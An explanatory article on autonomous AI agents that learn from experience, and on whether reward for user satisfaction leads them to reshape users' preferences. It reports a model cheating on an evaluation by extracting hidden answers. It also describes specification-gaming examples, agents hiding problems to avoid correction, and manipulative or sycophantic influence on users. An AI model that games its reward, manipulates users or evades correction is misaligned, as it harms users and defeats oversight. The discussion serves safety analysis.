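# Autonomous AI agents that learn and act on their own, and the risk that they reshape human preferences without consent

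## What it means for an AI agent to act, to learn and to change what someone wants

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using the result of each one to choose the next. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them to write software, answer customers and arrange travel, and an agent may work for the same person for months. Developers train many of these systems on the results of their actions, including whether users liked them. Some researchers in AI safety, psychology and philosophy argue that such agents could change what their users believe, want and value without the users noticing or agreeing, though others think this worry is exaggerated.

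### Agents and chatbots

The word "agent" has no standard definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use.

A more usable test is whether a system works in a loop, where it observes its situation, decides on a step, takes it, then observes the result and decides again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it has such a loop. Self-driving cars and chess engines also pass this test. "Decides" is shorthand here. Reid and colleagues say that an agent plans when its output would count as planning if a human had produced it, and they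 imply nothing about understanding or intent.

A chatbot that answers once can suggest a flight and three hotels, but the traveller does the rest. In an example from Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, an agent books the flight, tries another airline if the best one is full, and allows for the traveller's peanut allergy when it reserves a restaurant. The traveller is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's output into clicks and purchases, feeds the results back to the model, and supplies it with tools, instructions and memory. Many products still sold as chatbots now search the web and remember their users, so the line between chatbots and agents has blurred.

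How much an agent does without asking is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels of user involvement for one example agent whose model and tools stay the same. A booking agent might stop for approval before every payment, or report back only after it has paid for the whole trip.

### Reward and horizon

Reward is the score that training is designed to increase. It may depend on whether a coding agent's program passes its tests, or whether a user gives a personal assistant a thumbs-up. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. Nobody tells the system which action was right, and an action may affect the reward only many steps later. Most of this learning happens before release, but an agent that keeps notes on its principal can also change its behaviour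 afterwards.

An agent's horizon is how far into the future its training counts rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes a common way to set it, which is to discount later rewards using a number between zero and one. At zero, only the next reward counts. As the number approaches one, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

Clickbait is a simple example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest headline earns a news feed 2 points of reward a day. A misleading headline earns 3 points on the first day, but the reader then trusts the feed less, so it earns only 1 point on each later day. The misleading headline earns more over a horizon of one day (3 points against 2) but less over three days (5 against 6). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses clickbait as one of its cases and notes that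 YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A longer horizon can also do harm. An influence incentive exists when changing a person would raise the reward, even if nobody intended it. For example, a feed might earn more reward if a reader grew fonder of whatever it has most of. Changing someone usually takes time and lowers the reward at first, so it is worthwhile only if training counts the later gains. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive.

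### Beliefs, wants and values

The same paper describes a woman called Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. With a few added details, her case separates several things that everyday speech runs together:

- A belief describes how the world is. Alice believes that fried food is bad for her heart.
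- A passing want is a pull of the moment, such as a burger tonight.
- A goal is an outcome she will pursue by whatever means work: lower cholesterol by the summer.
- A commitment lasts longer and belongs to her idea of who she is. She sees herself as someone who looks after her body for her children's sake.
- A value is a lasting and general preference by which she judges her other wants. Hers might be health, or family, or enjoying life while it lasts.

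A preference, in the broad sense, is any disposition to favour one option over another, so everything on the list except the belief is a preference. The division of preferences into four layers follows *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which stresses that the layers coexist and often conflict. According to the psychologist Schwartz (2022), values differ from other preferences because they apply across different actions and situations and serve as standards for judging them. Beliefs still affect preferences. If an assistant convinces Alice that a certain burger is harmless, she may order it tonight without any change in her values.

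Alice's first request also expressed a meta-preference, a preference about what her own preferences should be or how they may change. She wanted her goal to outweigh her craving. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people care about how their preferences change as well as what they become. Someone may be glad to lose a taste for cigarettes after talking to a doctor, but object strongly to losing it through subliminal messages.

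Psychologists have good evidence that people often form their preferences when asked, rather than holding them in advance. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews experiments in which the way of asking changed the answer. In one, which Slovic and his colleague Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino and published in 1973, players saw two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The safer one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Players chose the two about equally often. Then they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

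Slovic's explanation is that a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize. When experimenters offered non-cash prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, these reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists who set out to discredit the finding kept reproducing it, and eliminated the reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

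It is less clear how much this applies outside the laboratory. *The Synthesis of Preference* accepts that people often construct their preferences, but argues that a great many real-world preferences are stable and that carefully engineered experiments may overstate the effect. Part of the disagreement is about what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences* (2011) distinguishes preferences that vary with context, as nearly all do, from preferences that people work out on the spot, which they do to varying degrees, depending partly on experience. A lifelong vegetarian doesn't have to work out whether to eat a steak, but someone choosing a pension fund for the first time probably has to work out what they want. An agent that asks that person "the cheaper one or the safer one?" has already shaped the answer.

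### Preference shifts and their baseline

A preference shift is a change in someone's preferences compared with what they would have been without the system. Comparing what someone wants now with what she wanted last year reveals little about her assistant's effect, because people also change as they age, move house and get bored of things. Carroll and colleagues define influence in the same way. Under their definition, a system has influence if it makes a person's preferences more or less likely to take certain paths than they would be if the system always did nothing.

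A music service that keeps a man of forty listening to what he liked at thirty has shifted his preferences if his taste would otherwise have changed.

The baseline is hard to observe because nobody can live the same year both with and without the agent. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) deals with this problem in the software that picks what appears in a feed. The paper's ideal comparison was a person who could see all the available content and had the capacity to weigh it. Since no such person exists, it used someone whose feed is random. It is not obvious what the random version would be for an agent that has handled a person's correspondence for a year. Experiments can use a control group, which works well for a ten-minute conversation but less well for a decade.

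A preference shift is not bad in itself. Teachers and therapists produce them for a living.

### Routes of influence

Suppose that over six months Alice's assistant moves her from home cooking to takeaways. It could have done so by four routes.

Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. The assistant might show Alice that delivery costs her less than the groceries she throws away, and she could check the sums. Simon (2026) defines persuasion similarly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

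Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. The assistant might invent a health benefit, or send its suggestions late in the evening when Alice is tired and hungry. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use "persuasion" for both manipulation and open argument, and call the latter "rational persuasion", so "persuasion" in an experiment may include manipulation. They also doubt that the two can be sharply separated. An assistant that gave Alice only true figures, all of them favourable to takeaways, would fall somewhere between them. Definitions of manipulation also differ, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists incentives, intent, covertness and harm as features they can include.

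An agent can influence a person's choice without making any argument, by controlling the options. If the assistant lists six restaurants and no recipes, Alice chooses freely, but only from options that the assistant selected. Behavioural scientists call the setting in which people choose "choice architecture". An agent has more control over this setting than a web page does, because it can search for options, discard some and make decisions without showing the user anything.

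Habit and attachment work through repetition. The assistant orders every Friday until a Friday without a delivery feels wrong. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes before the preference and produces it. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people liked an option more after an arbitrary choice, but only if they believed they had made the choice themselves. The effect disappeared when they thought a computer had chosen. So handing decisions to an agent might weaken this mechanism. But people can still become attached to the agent itself, and Kanwal and Tran cite users who come to depend on AI therapists and AI romantic partners as their main source of support.

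Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. A model can be sycophantic without saying anything false. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses "social sycophancy" for output that affirms users' actions and self-image. This is hard to detect in any single conversation because personal questions rarely have a known right answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts agreement as sycophantic if it displaces independent judgment or a correction that the user needed, so warmth alone does not qualify.

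Deference is letting an AI's recommendation settle a question that one could have judged oneself. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends counting the machine's output as one reason among others rather than letting it replace one's own judgment. Deference is often sensible, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of the calculator, which most people trust over their own arithmetic. But the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't depend on who is asking. Whether to leave a job or a marriage depends largely on what the person wants, so it is less clear what the machine would be more accurate about.

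### The concern, and where people disagree about it

The concern has three parts. First, an agent changes what a person believes, wants or values, compared with what would have happened without it. Second, the person does not notice the change or does not see where it comes from. Third, the person never agreed to be changed in that way. Any of these can occur without the others. A man who asks a therapy chatbot to cure his fear of flying watches for the change and has agreed to it. A woman may notice that her news assistant has made her angrier, but never have agreed to that. Showing that a change occurred requires a comparison with a baseline, showing that it went unnoticed requires evidence about what people notice, and showing that the person never agreed requires an account of what would count as agreement.

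People may not notice when their own preferences change. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for the one they rejected. People often fail to notice the swap, explain why they made a choice they never made, and seconds later show a stronger preference for the option they had rejected. The effect may be smaller than it first appeared, because *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that many participants do detect the swap but don't always say so.

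There are four competing views of the danger. Developers of agents emphasise that people can hand over drudgery and spend more time on what matters to them. Carroll and colleagues argue that training an agent to satisfy people can reward it for making them easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran see a wider problem, because they think any system that structures people's choices helps to form their preferences, whatever it is rewarded for. Simon grants that AI can persuade but expects the effect to stay limited, because it is hard to win people's attention and change settled views. The disagreement is about whether training really produces agents that manipulate people, how much AI changes people's opinions and actions, whether it also changes their values, what consent to such change would require, and whether design or law can limit it.

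## How long-running agents are built, and the case for building them

An agent that works for the same person for months has to store what it learns between tasks, because a language model on its own retains nothing between sessions. It can store this in the model itself, in notes about the user, or in the instructions and tools around the model. The user has more control over the notes, which she can read and delete, than over the model, because she can't find out what it has learned from people like her by looking through the billions of numbers inside it.

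### Three places where an agent can learn

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and training adjusts them. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, repeating this second stage as they revise the model. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Continual Learning in Transition* that each round can erode what earlier rounds established. They review experiments in which models lost some of their knowledge and reasoning ability when trained on new tasks, and others in which models lost part of their safety training. Some of the apparent loss was recoverable. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on examples collected beforehand.

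An AI product's model weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Retraining a large model after every session would cost too much, and training it on a few recent conversations damages its general abilities, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* Users' conversations can still affect the next model's weights if the company keeps them and uses them for training.

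Memory works faster. The harness saves notes during or after a conversation, searches them when a new request arrives, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The model itself doesn't change, but the added notes may change its answer. Several consumer products already do this.

Memory is part of the harness, but an agent can also change the rest of the harness: its standing instructions, its saved procedures (known as skills), its tools, and the code that runs the loop. After filing an expense claim wrongly twice, for example, an agent might write itself a procedure for the third attempt. Chen and colleagues call agents of this kind "self-evolving" and write each update as

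c(t+1) = f(c(t), H(t))

Here c is the harness, H is the record of tasks so far and their results, and f is the rewriting method. The weights do not appear because they do not change. Products let people add instructions and tools by hand, but agents that rewrite their own instructions and code are still mostly a research subject.

Much of what an agent does while working is not learning in this sense. A model may try twenty solutions to a problem and keep the best one, but it usually carries nothing over to the next problem. Hou and colleagues use persistence to distinguish learning from this kind of activity.

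A long task also differs from long service. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task ends when its objective is met, even if that takes forty hours. An agent that arranges someone's travel for two years may do only short tasks, but the traveller's preferences and earlier decisions carry over from each trip to the next. Dou and colleagues want agents to maintain this shared background through "lifecycle tasks". If a user asks for a report and wants the same format in future, writing the report is an ordinary task and saving the format is a lifecycle task. Other lifecycle tasks would correct an outdated preference or prepare for a need the user has not expressed. An agent built this way keeps its own account of what its user wants and revises it without being told to.

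### Personal agents on sale in 2026

Meta launched Muse, a consumer agent, in the US in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can fill in forms, try to get a bill lowered, or adjust a training plan as the user's life changes. It also makes suggestions unprompted and can act on details the user mentioned only once.

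The announcement also lists controls. Users choose which apps Muse connects to, and whether it can send email or only read it. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as purchases, and a separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse does on the internet. Users can see a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, and can tell it to "forget" particular things. Meta executives told Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised.

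Muse is free for most people, and heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month. It carries no advertising, and Meta keeps conversations with Muse separate from its ad systems. However, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the company was exploring commerce as another source of revenue. If Meta took a commission on purchases, its income would depend on what Muse suggested. This would give Muse an influence incentive only if sales also affected its reward in training, but Meta could still instruct Muse to favour particular sellers.

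In January 2026 Google let its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, searches, photos and YouTube data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026). The feature, called Personal Intelligence, launched in the US as a beta. An assistant with this access starts with years of evidence about its user, most of which the user never intended as an instruction. The evidence can also be ambiguous, because a search for divorce lawyers leaves the same record whether the user wants a divorce or is helping a friend.

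Other companies have concentrated on office work. In *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, Osmonbekov (2026) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, which automates presentations and other multi-step tasks, and Google's Gemini Spark, which drafts emails and manages calendars.

### Six months with one agent

An invented example shows how these parts work together. Joel, a 44-year-old teacher, asks a personal agent in January to help him get fitter. The agent has roughly the functions that Meta describes, and it can also save its own procedures.

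In the first week, Joel connects his calendar and lets the agent read his email. It stores four notes: he wants to be fitter by the summer, he is free on Saturday mornings, he can spend £40 a month, and he has a sore knee. He mentioned the knee once, while complaining about stairs.

In February the agent suggests swimming, which is easy on the knee. Joel declines twice without giving a reason, first because he has a cold and then because his sister is visiting. The agent stores a fifth note, "does not enjoy swimming". It guessed this from the two refusals but didn't record it as a guess. Dou and colleagues discuss a similar problem with procedures, where a single failure doesn't show that a procedure is out of date, because the failure may reflect either a one-off exception or a lasting change.

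In March Joel asks what he could do on Saturday. The harness finds the note about swimming and passes it to the model with his question. The model suggests a cycling group and a gentle hike. Joel picks the cycling group and enjoys it, unaware that there was nearly a third option.

By April the agent has turned this success into a skill. Every Thursday it checks the weather, finds two rides and puts the one most like last week's at the top. Joel has authorised bookings under £15, so the agent no longer asks about them. By June he owns a better bike, has friends in the group and calls himself a cyclist. He is also fitter, as he wanted to be. Without the agent he might have found the cycling group anyway, or become a keen swimmer, so it is unclear whether this is a preference shift.

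Nothing Joel did has changed the model's weights, unless the developer has released a new version trained partly on conversations like his. By default Meta can use the queries people send to its models, but Muse users can opt out of having their interactions used for training. Meta's announcement doesn't explain how the training would work. In Joel's case the useful data would include his request, the two options, his choice and any later complaint. If a developer rewarded suggestions that users accepted, the next model would be more likely to make suggestions of that kind to everyone, including people who had opted out.

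Joel could correct some of this by telling the agent to forget the note on swimming, if he knew about it. A record of everything the agent has done would probably not alert him, because leaving out the pool was not an action. Deleting the note also would not undo any training that has already happened.

### Tests of learning from experience

The story assumes that the agent becomes steadily better at serving Joel. Chen and colleagues tested whether self-evolving agents improve steadily when the work keeps changing. They used one model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and kept its weights fixed. The agents worked through blocks of 50 tasks, such as querying a database, handling requests with software tools or running simulated science experiments. Nobody told them when the kind of task changed. At the end of each block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the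 sequence.

One study compared three methods. ReasoningBank saves lessons from finished tasks and retrieves the one most similar to the current request. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness edits the whole workspace, including the instructions, skills and control code, and keeps an edit only if it improves results on the current kind of task.

The gains were small. Averaged over four sequences, GEPA finished with a success rate 3.7 percentage points above that of the starting harness, ReasoningBank 2.5 points above and Meta-Harness 1.4 points above. In a sequence of three databases, GEPA and Meta-Harness ended slightly worse than they began.

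One sequence is especially relevant to personal agents. In the first block, requests lacked some necessary information, so the agent had to ask the user for it. In the second block, requests were complete, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA raised success on incomplete requests from 53.8% to 69.3%, but after the second block the success rate on those requests had fallen back to 56.3%. ReasoningBank lost 8 of the 12.5 points it had gained. Meta-Harness kept its gain on incomplete requests but ended 2 points below its starting level on complete ones.

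Chen and colleagues blame the design of the methods. A single set of instructions applies to every task, so a rule written for one kind of work interferes with another or disappears when the agent rewrites the instructions. Retrieving notes by similarity avoids some of these problems but fails when similar requests need different treatment. Joel might want his agent to consult him about a hotel for his parents but not one for himself.

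The experiment used sequences of 100 to 200 tasks, and the agent found out after each training task whether it had succeeded. Joel's agent gets much vaguer feedback, and its user may also change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would follow a real person's changing wishes, but it shows that an agent can keep adapting and still become worse at something its user relies on.

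### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time, which it calls the model's "time horizon". This is unrelated to the horizon over which training counts rewards. It also differs from the time the agent spends working, since an agent may finish a task that takes a person eight hours much sooner.

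The length of tasks that AI agents can finish grew quickly during 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the longest would be around 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one in five chance of more than 40. By November, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

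In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in the full title that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure". This is partly because METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long a person would take to do them. Cotra's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data with more uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain. A consistent error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 40 hours could mean anything from about 17 to 92.

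When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness.

The November update also included work that requires judgment, and the models did worse on it. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, connects this gap with reinforcement learning. This method works well for code and maths, where a computer can check the answer, but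 is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

Results from real workplaces are also lower than the headline figures. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Such comparisons are hard partly because a benchmark sets out the task in full, which a colleague's request usually doesn't do.

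A personal agent has to do some tasks whose results it can check, such as booking two weeks of travel, and others whose results it can't, such as helping someone decide whether to move abroad. Current evidence suggests that models are worse at the second kind, which gives people a reason to be cautious about deferring to them on such questions. An agent that is worse at these tasks can still do harm, because bad advice can also change what someone wants.

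### The case for agents that learn from experience

One argument for personal agents is that they save time. In an August 2026 essay, which Osmonbekov quotes, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg describes an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf". It monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives him feedback. His daughter loves baking, so it plans recipes for the two of them each weekend, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions as they bake. Zuckerberg calls the goal "personal superintelligence". Wang describes it as helping people achieve their goals and build things they could not have built otherwise.

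Sherry Turkle of MIT, who studies people's relationships with technology, told Osmonbekov that this would "delegate things that other people savor". She asked what the AI was doing that a loving father couldn't do or wouldn't want to. On Zuckerberg's account, though, he and his daughter still bake together, and the agent does the planning and shopping. A parent with one free hour at the weekend might reasonably prefer to spend it baking rather than shopping. Another might enjoy choosing the recipe as much as the baking. An agent that asks which parts people want to do themselves could suit both.

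Agents might also help people act on their own long-term aims. Joel had wanted to exercise for years before he asked for help. An assistant with no memory between conversations can give him a good plan in January, but it can't notice in March that he has stopped following it. If someone's passing desires keep overriding her commitments, an agent that remembers those commitments could give her more control over her life.

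*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025), makes the most developed argument for building agents that learn throughout their working lives. Models have learned by imitation, from human writing and human judgments, but the paper argues that in subjects such as maths and coding, most of the human data that could improve a strong model has been used or soon will be. Human data also can't contain discoveries that humans have not yet made. Agents therefore need data that they generate by acting and observing what happens. The paper's example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks them. It became the first AI program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

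Silver and Sutton want agents to have a continuous "stream" of experience lasting months or years instead of short, separate conversations. A health agent could follow someone's sleep and activity over many months and adjust its advice to the trends. Some steps might bring no immediate benefit, or even make things worse at first, but help over the whole period. The first week of a running programme can be painful, for example, so an agent would need to be trained to value long-term results in order to recommend it.

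Silver and Sutton also want to change where the reward comes from. At present, an expert often judges a model's proposed action before anyone has tried it. They call this "prejudgement" and argue that it prevents an agent from discovering anything the expert would underrate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For example, a cake recipe would be judged by reports from people who ate the cake rather than by an expert's prediction from reading the recipe. A health assistant might use resting heart rate, sleep and activity as signals, and a language tutor might use exam results.

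No single measurement captures what a person wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and output a single number as the reward. The user's feedback would adjust how the network selects and combines measurements. They describe this as optimisation at two levels, in which the user's feedback guides the choice of reward and the agent pursues that reward.

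Joel's case, with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Suppose his agent's reward for a day is the number of steps he takes, in thousands, plus the number of hours he sleeps. A demanding plan gives him 14,000 steps and six hours of sleep, which scores 20. A gentler plan gives him 9,000 steps and eight hours, which scores 17, so the agent recommends the demanding one. After two weeks, Joel complains that he is exhausted, and the system halves the weight on steps and doubles the weight on sleep. The demanding plan now scores 19 (7 plus 12) and the gentler plan 20.5 (4.5 plus 16), so the agent recommends the gentler one. Joel's single complaint has changed how the agent will rank every later plan, which is what Silver and Sutton mean when they write that a small amount of human data could support a great deal of autonomous learning.

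Silver and Sutton regard the ability to correct the reward as a safety advantage. People already set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits a loophole or neglects long-term wellbeing. An agent could likewise detect that its behaviour was causing concern or distress and adapt, while a fixed system would carry on. They add that learning from the physical world takes time, as when a drug designed with AI still needs trials, and that this may slow AI's self-improvement.

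They accept that the approach also has risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that reason in less human ways may be harder to understand. They write that the correction process does not guarantee perfect alignment, so the agent's goals might still differ from what people intended.

It is also uncertain how well the approach would carry over from maths to a person's life. AlphaProof could check a hundred million proofs, but six months with Joel yield about 180 nights of sleep data. A developer would probably have to pool many users' experience, which again raises the problem of one person's agent learning from what other people accepted. Heart rate is easy to measure, but whether someone's life is going well is hard to define and slow to confirm.

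### Byrnes's objection and the replies to it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will learn mainly from experience. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that they have not explained how to choose a reward that would make such an agent safe.

Byrnes's first objection is that a capable agent could maximise the measurements themselves. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent could score more by fastening the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, drugging the user would raise its score. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning that the system does what the reward measures instead of what its designers meant. The examples are extreme because Byrnes is writing about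 agents much more capable than today's, but METR found a milder case of the same thing when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers.

Byrnes doesn't think a two-level reward solves this. On his reading of the proposal, which he admits may be wrong, the user's approval would determine which of many possible combinations of measurements is used. If a capable agent could game every combination, choosing cleverly among them would not help. In Joel's case, changing the weights on steps and sleep does nothing about the paint shaker. Adding the user's happiness to the reward gives the agent another way to score, because it could pressure or alter the person to produce more signs of happiness.

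Another difficulty is that an agent may not pursue the reward its designers chose. Many reinforcement-learning systems learn to estimate how good each situation is and use that estimate to plan, but it can differ from the true reward in situations the agent has never encountered. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug that would feel rewarding because they have learned to value other things. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward. People usually welcome this ability in themselves, but a developer who had to predict an agent's behavior would welcome it much less.

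The central disagreement is over whether developers will be able to keep correcting these agents. Developers already fix badly behaved agents by turning them off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work for a while. He argues that it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat intervention as an obstacle, because the agent could then hide the problem until developers could no longer intervene. Shortening the horizon would reduce the danger, since an agent that counts only the next hour's fitness has little reason to prevent a correction next week. But the agent would also lose the ability to make long-term plans, one of the main reasons for building it.

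The best reply to Byrnes is that he describes a kind of agent that does not yet exist. Today's agents run on language models, which take much of their behaviour from human writing, and Byrnes counts their apparent kindness as some evidence in their favour. He believes the danger grows as more of a system's abilities come from reinforcement learning. Developers who kept a strong base of human data and gradually added learning from experience would have time to see whether he was right.

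Supporters can also argue that the reward does not have to be a crude step count. The network that Silver and Sutton propose would take in what Joel says as well as his measurements, so it could learn that he did not want his tracker on a paint shaker. Byrnes answers that such a network must also learn from some data and some measure of success, which an agent could game too. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he stresses that designers write reward functions in code, not ordinary language. This point is weaker against a network that has learned to interpret ordinary language, but such a network can still make mistakes, and an agent that searches for high scores will tend to find those mistakes.

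In the discussion below his 2025 essay, Byrnes predicted that companies would soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without needing any new ideas. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than a year later, suggest that he was too optimistic about this part of the problem, though METR notes that the prompts and the harness can also affect how often a model cheats. But the evaluators caught the cheating, and the developer could still retrain the model, so Silver and Sutton's gradual correction has a chance of working in this situation. Byrnes's main claim is about agents that could prevent such correction, and evidence from current models can't settle that.

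Silver has sounded more cautious in conversation than in the paper. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he does not claim to have the answers and that making such feedback safe will need an enormous amount of research. Byrnes thinks a suitable reward probably exists but that nobody has found it. They disagree mainly about whether trial and error is likely to solve the problem.

Correcting the agent depends on Joel complaining when something is wrong, and he will not complain if the agent has gradually changed what he finds acceptable. The agent could fail him this way without resisting its developers.

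## The case that agents rewarded for satisfaction will change the people they serve

An agent rewarded for satisfying its users can raise its score by giving them what they want, or by changing what they want to something easier to provide. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and, later, Carroll and colleagues have argued that training will favour changing users' preferences whenever that earns more reward, even if nobody intended it. The argument began with social media feeds, and its clearest examples still come from them.

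### Russell's argument about clicks

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considers the software that picks what people see on social media. Companies typically design it to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues that the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to learn what each user likes and show more of it. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage.

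An agent rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making a user more predictable, even if she is no keener on reading than before. Suppose a reader wants articles about football on half her visits and cooking on the other half, and the feed can't predict which. Its top recommendation gets a click half the time. If she loses interest in cooking, it gets a click every time. Russell believes that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so software that maximises clicks would benefit from making people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

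According to the forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but existing ones probably don't. Making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it might be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Some apparent cases also involve no change of taste. A viewer who discovers a new YouTube channel may reliably click on its next ten videos because she now knows it exists. According to a reply to the post, Facebook had at least experimented with adjusting its notifications using a reinforcement learning method that can plan ahead, though it was unclear whether a method without planning would have done as well.

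Platform data can't easily settle the matter. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that when a system keeps relearning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned more about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. They cite simulations in which changing users does raise a system's score. But simulated users change only in the ways their programmers allowed, so these results support Russell's reasoning more than his account of what has happened.

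### Finding an incentive in a diagram

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a general test for whether an agent could gain by influencing something. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One point stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward, and the rest for the other relevant factors.

For a feed, the decision is which posts to show and the reward is the user's clicks. The posts affect the clicks directly, because some posts suit the user better than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect what she clicks on. The diagram therefore has two routes from the decision to the reward:

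- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's changed opinions → clicks

On the second route, the user's opinions are a means of getting clicks. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. To test for one, imagine that the feed shows its usual post, but the user's opinions turn out as if she had seen a different post. If her expected clicks would be different, the feed can gain or lose reward through her opinions. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

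E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. U is the total reward, X is the thing the agent might influence (here, opinions), and X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. E is the expected value given what the agent can observe.

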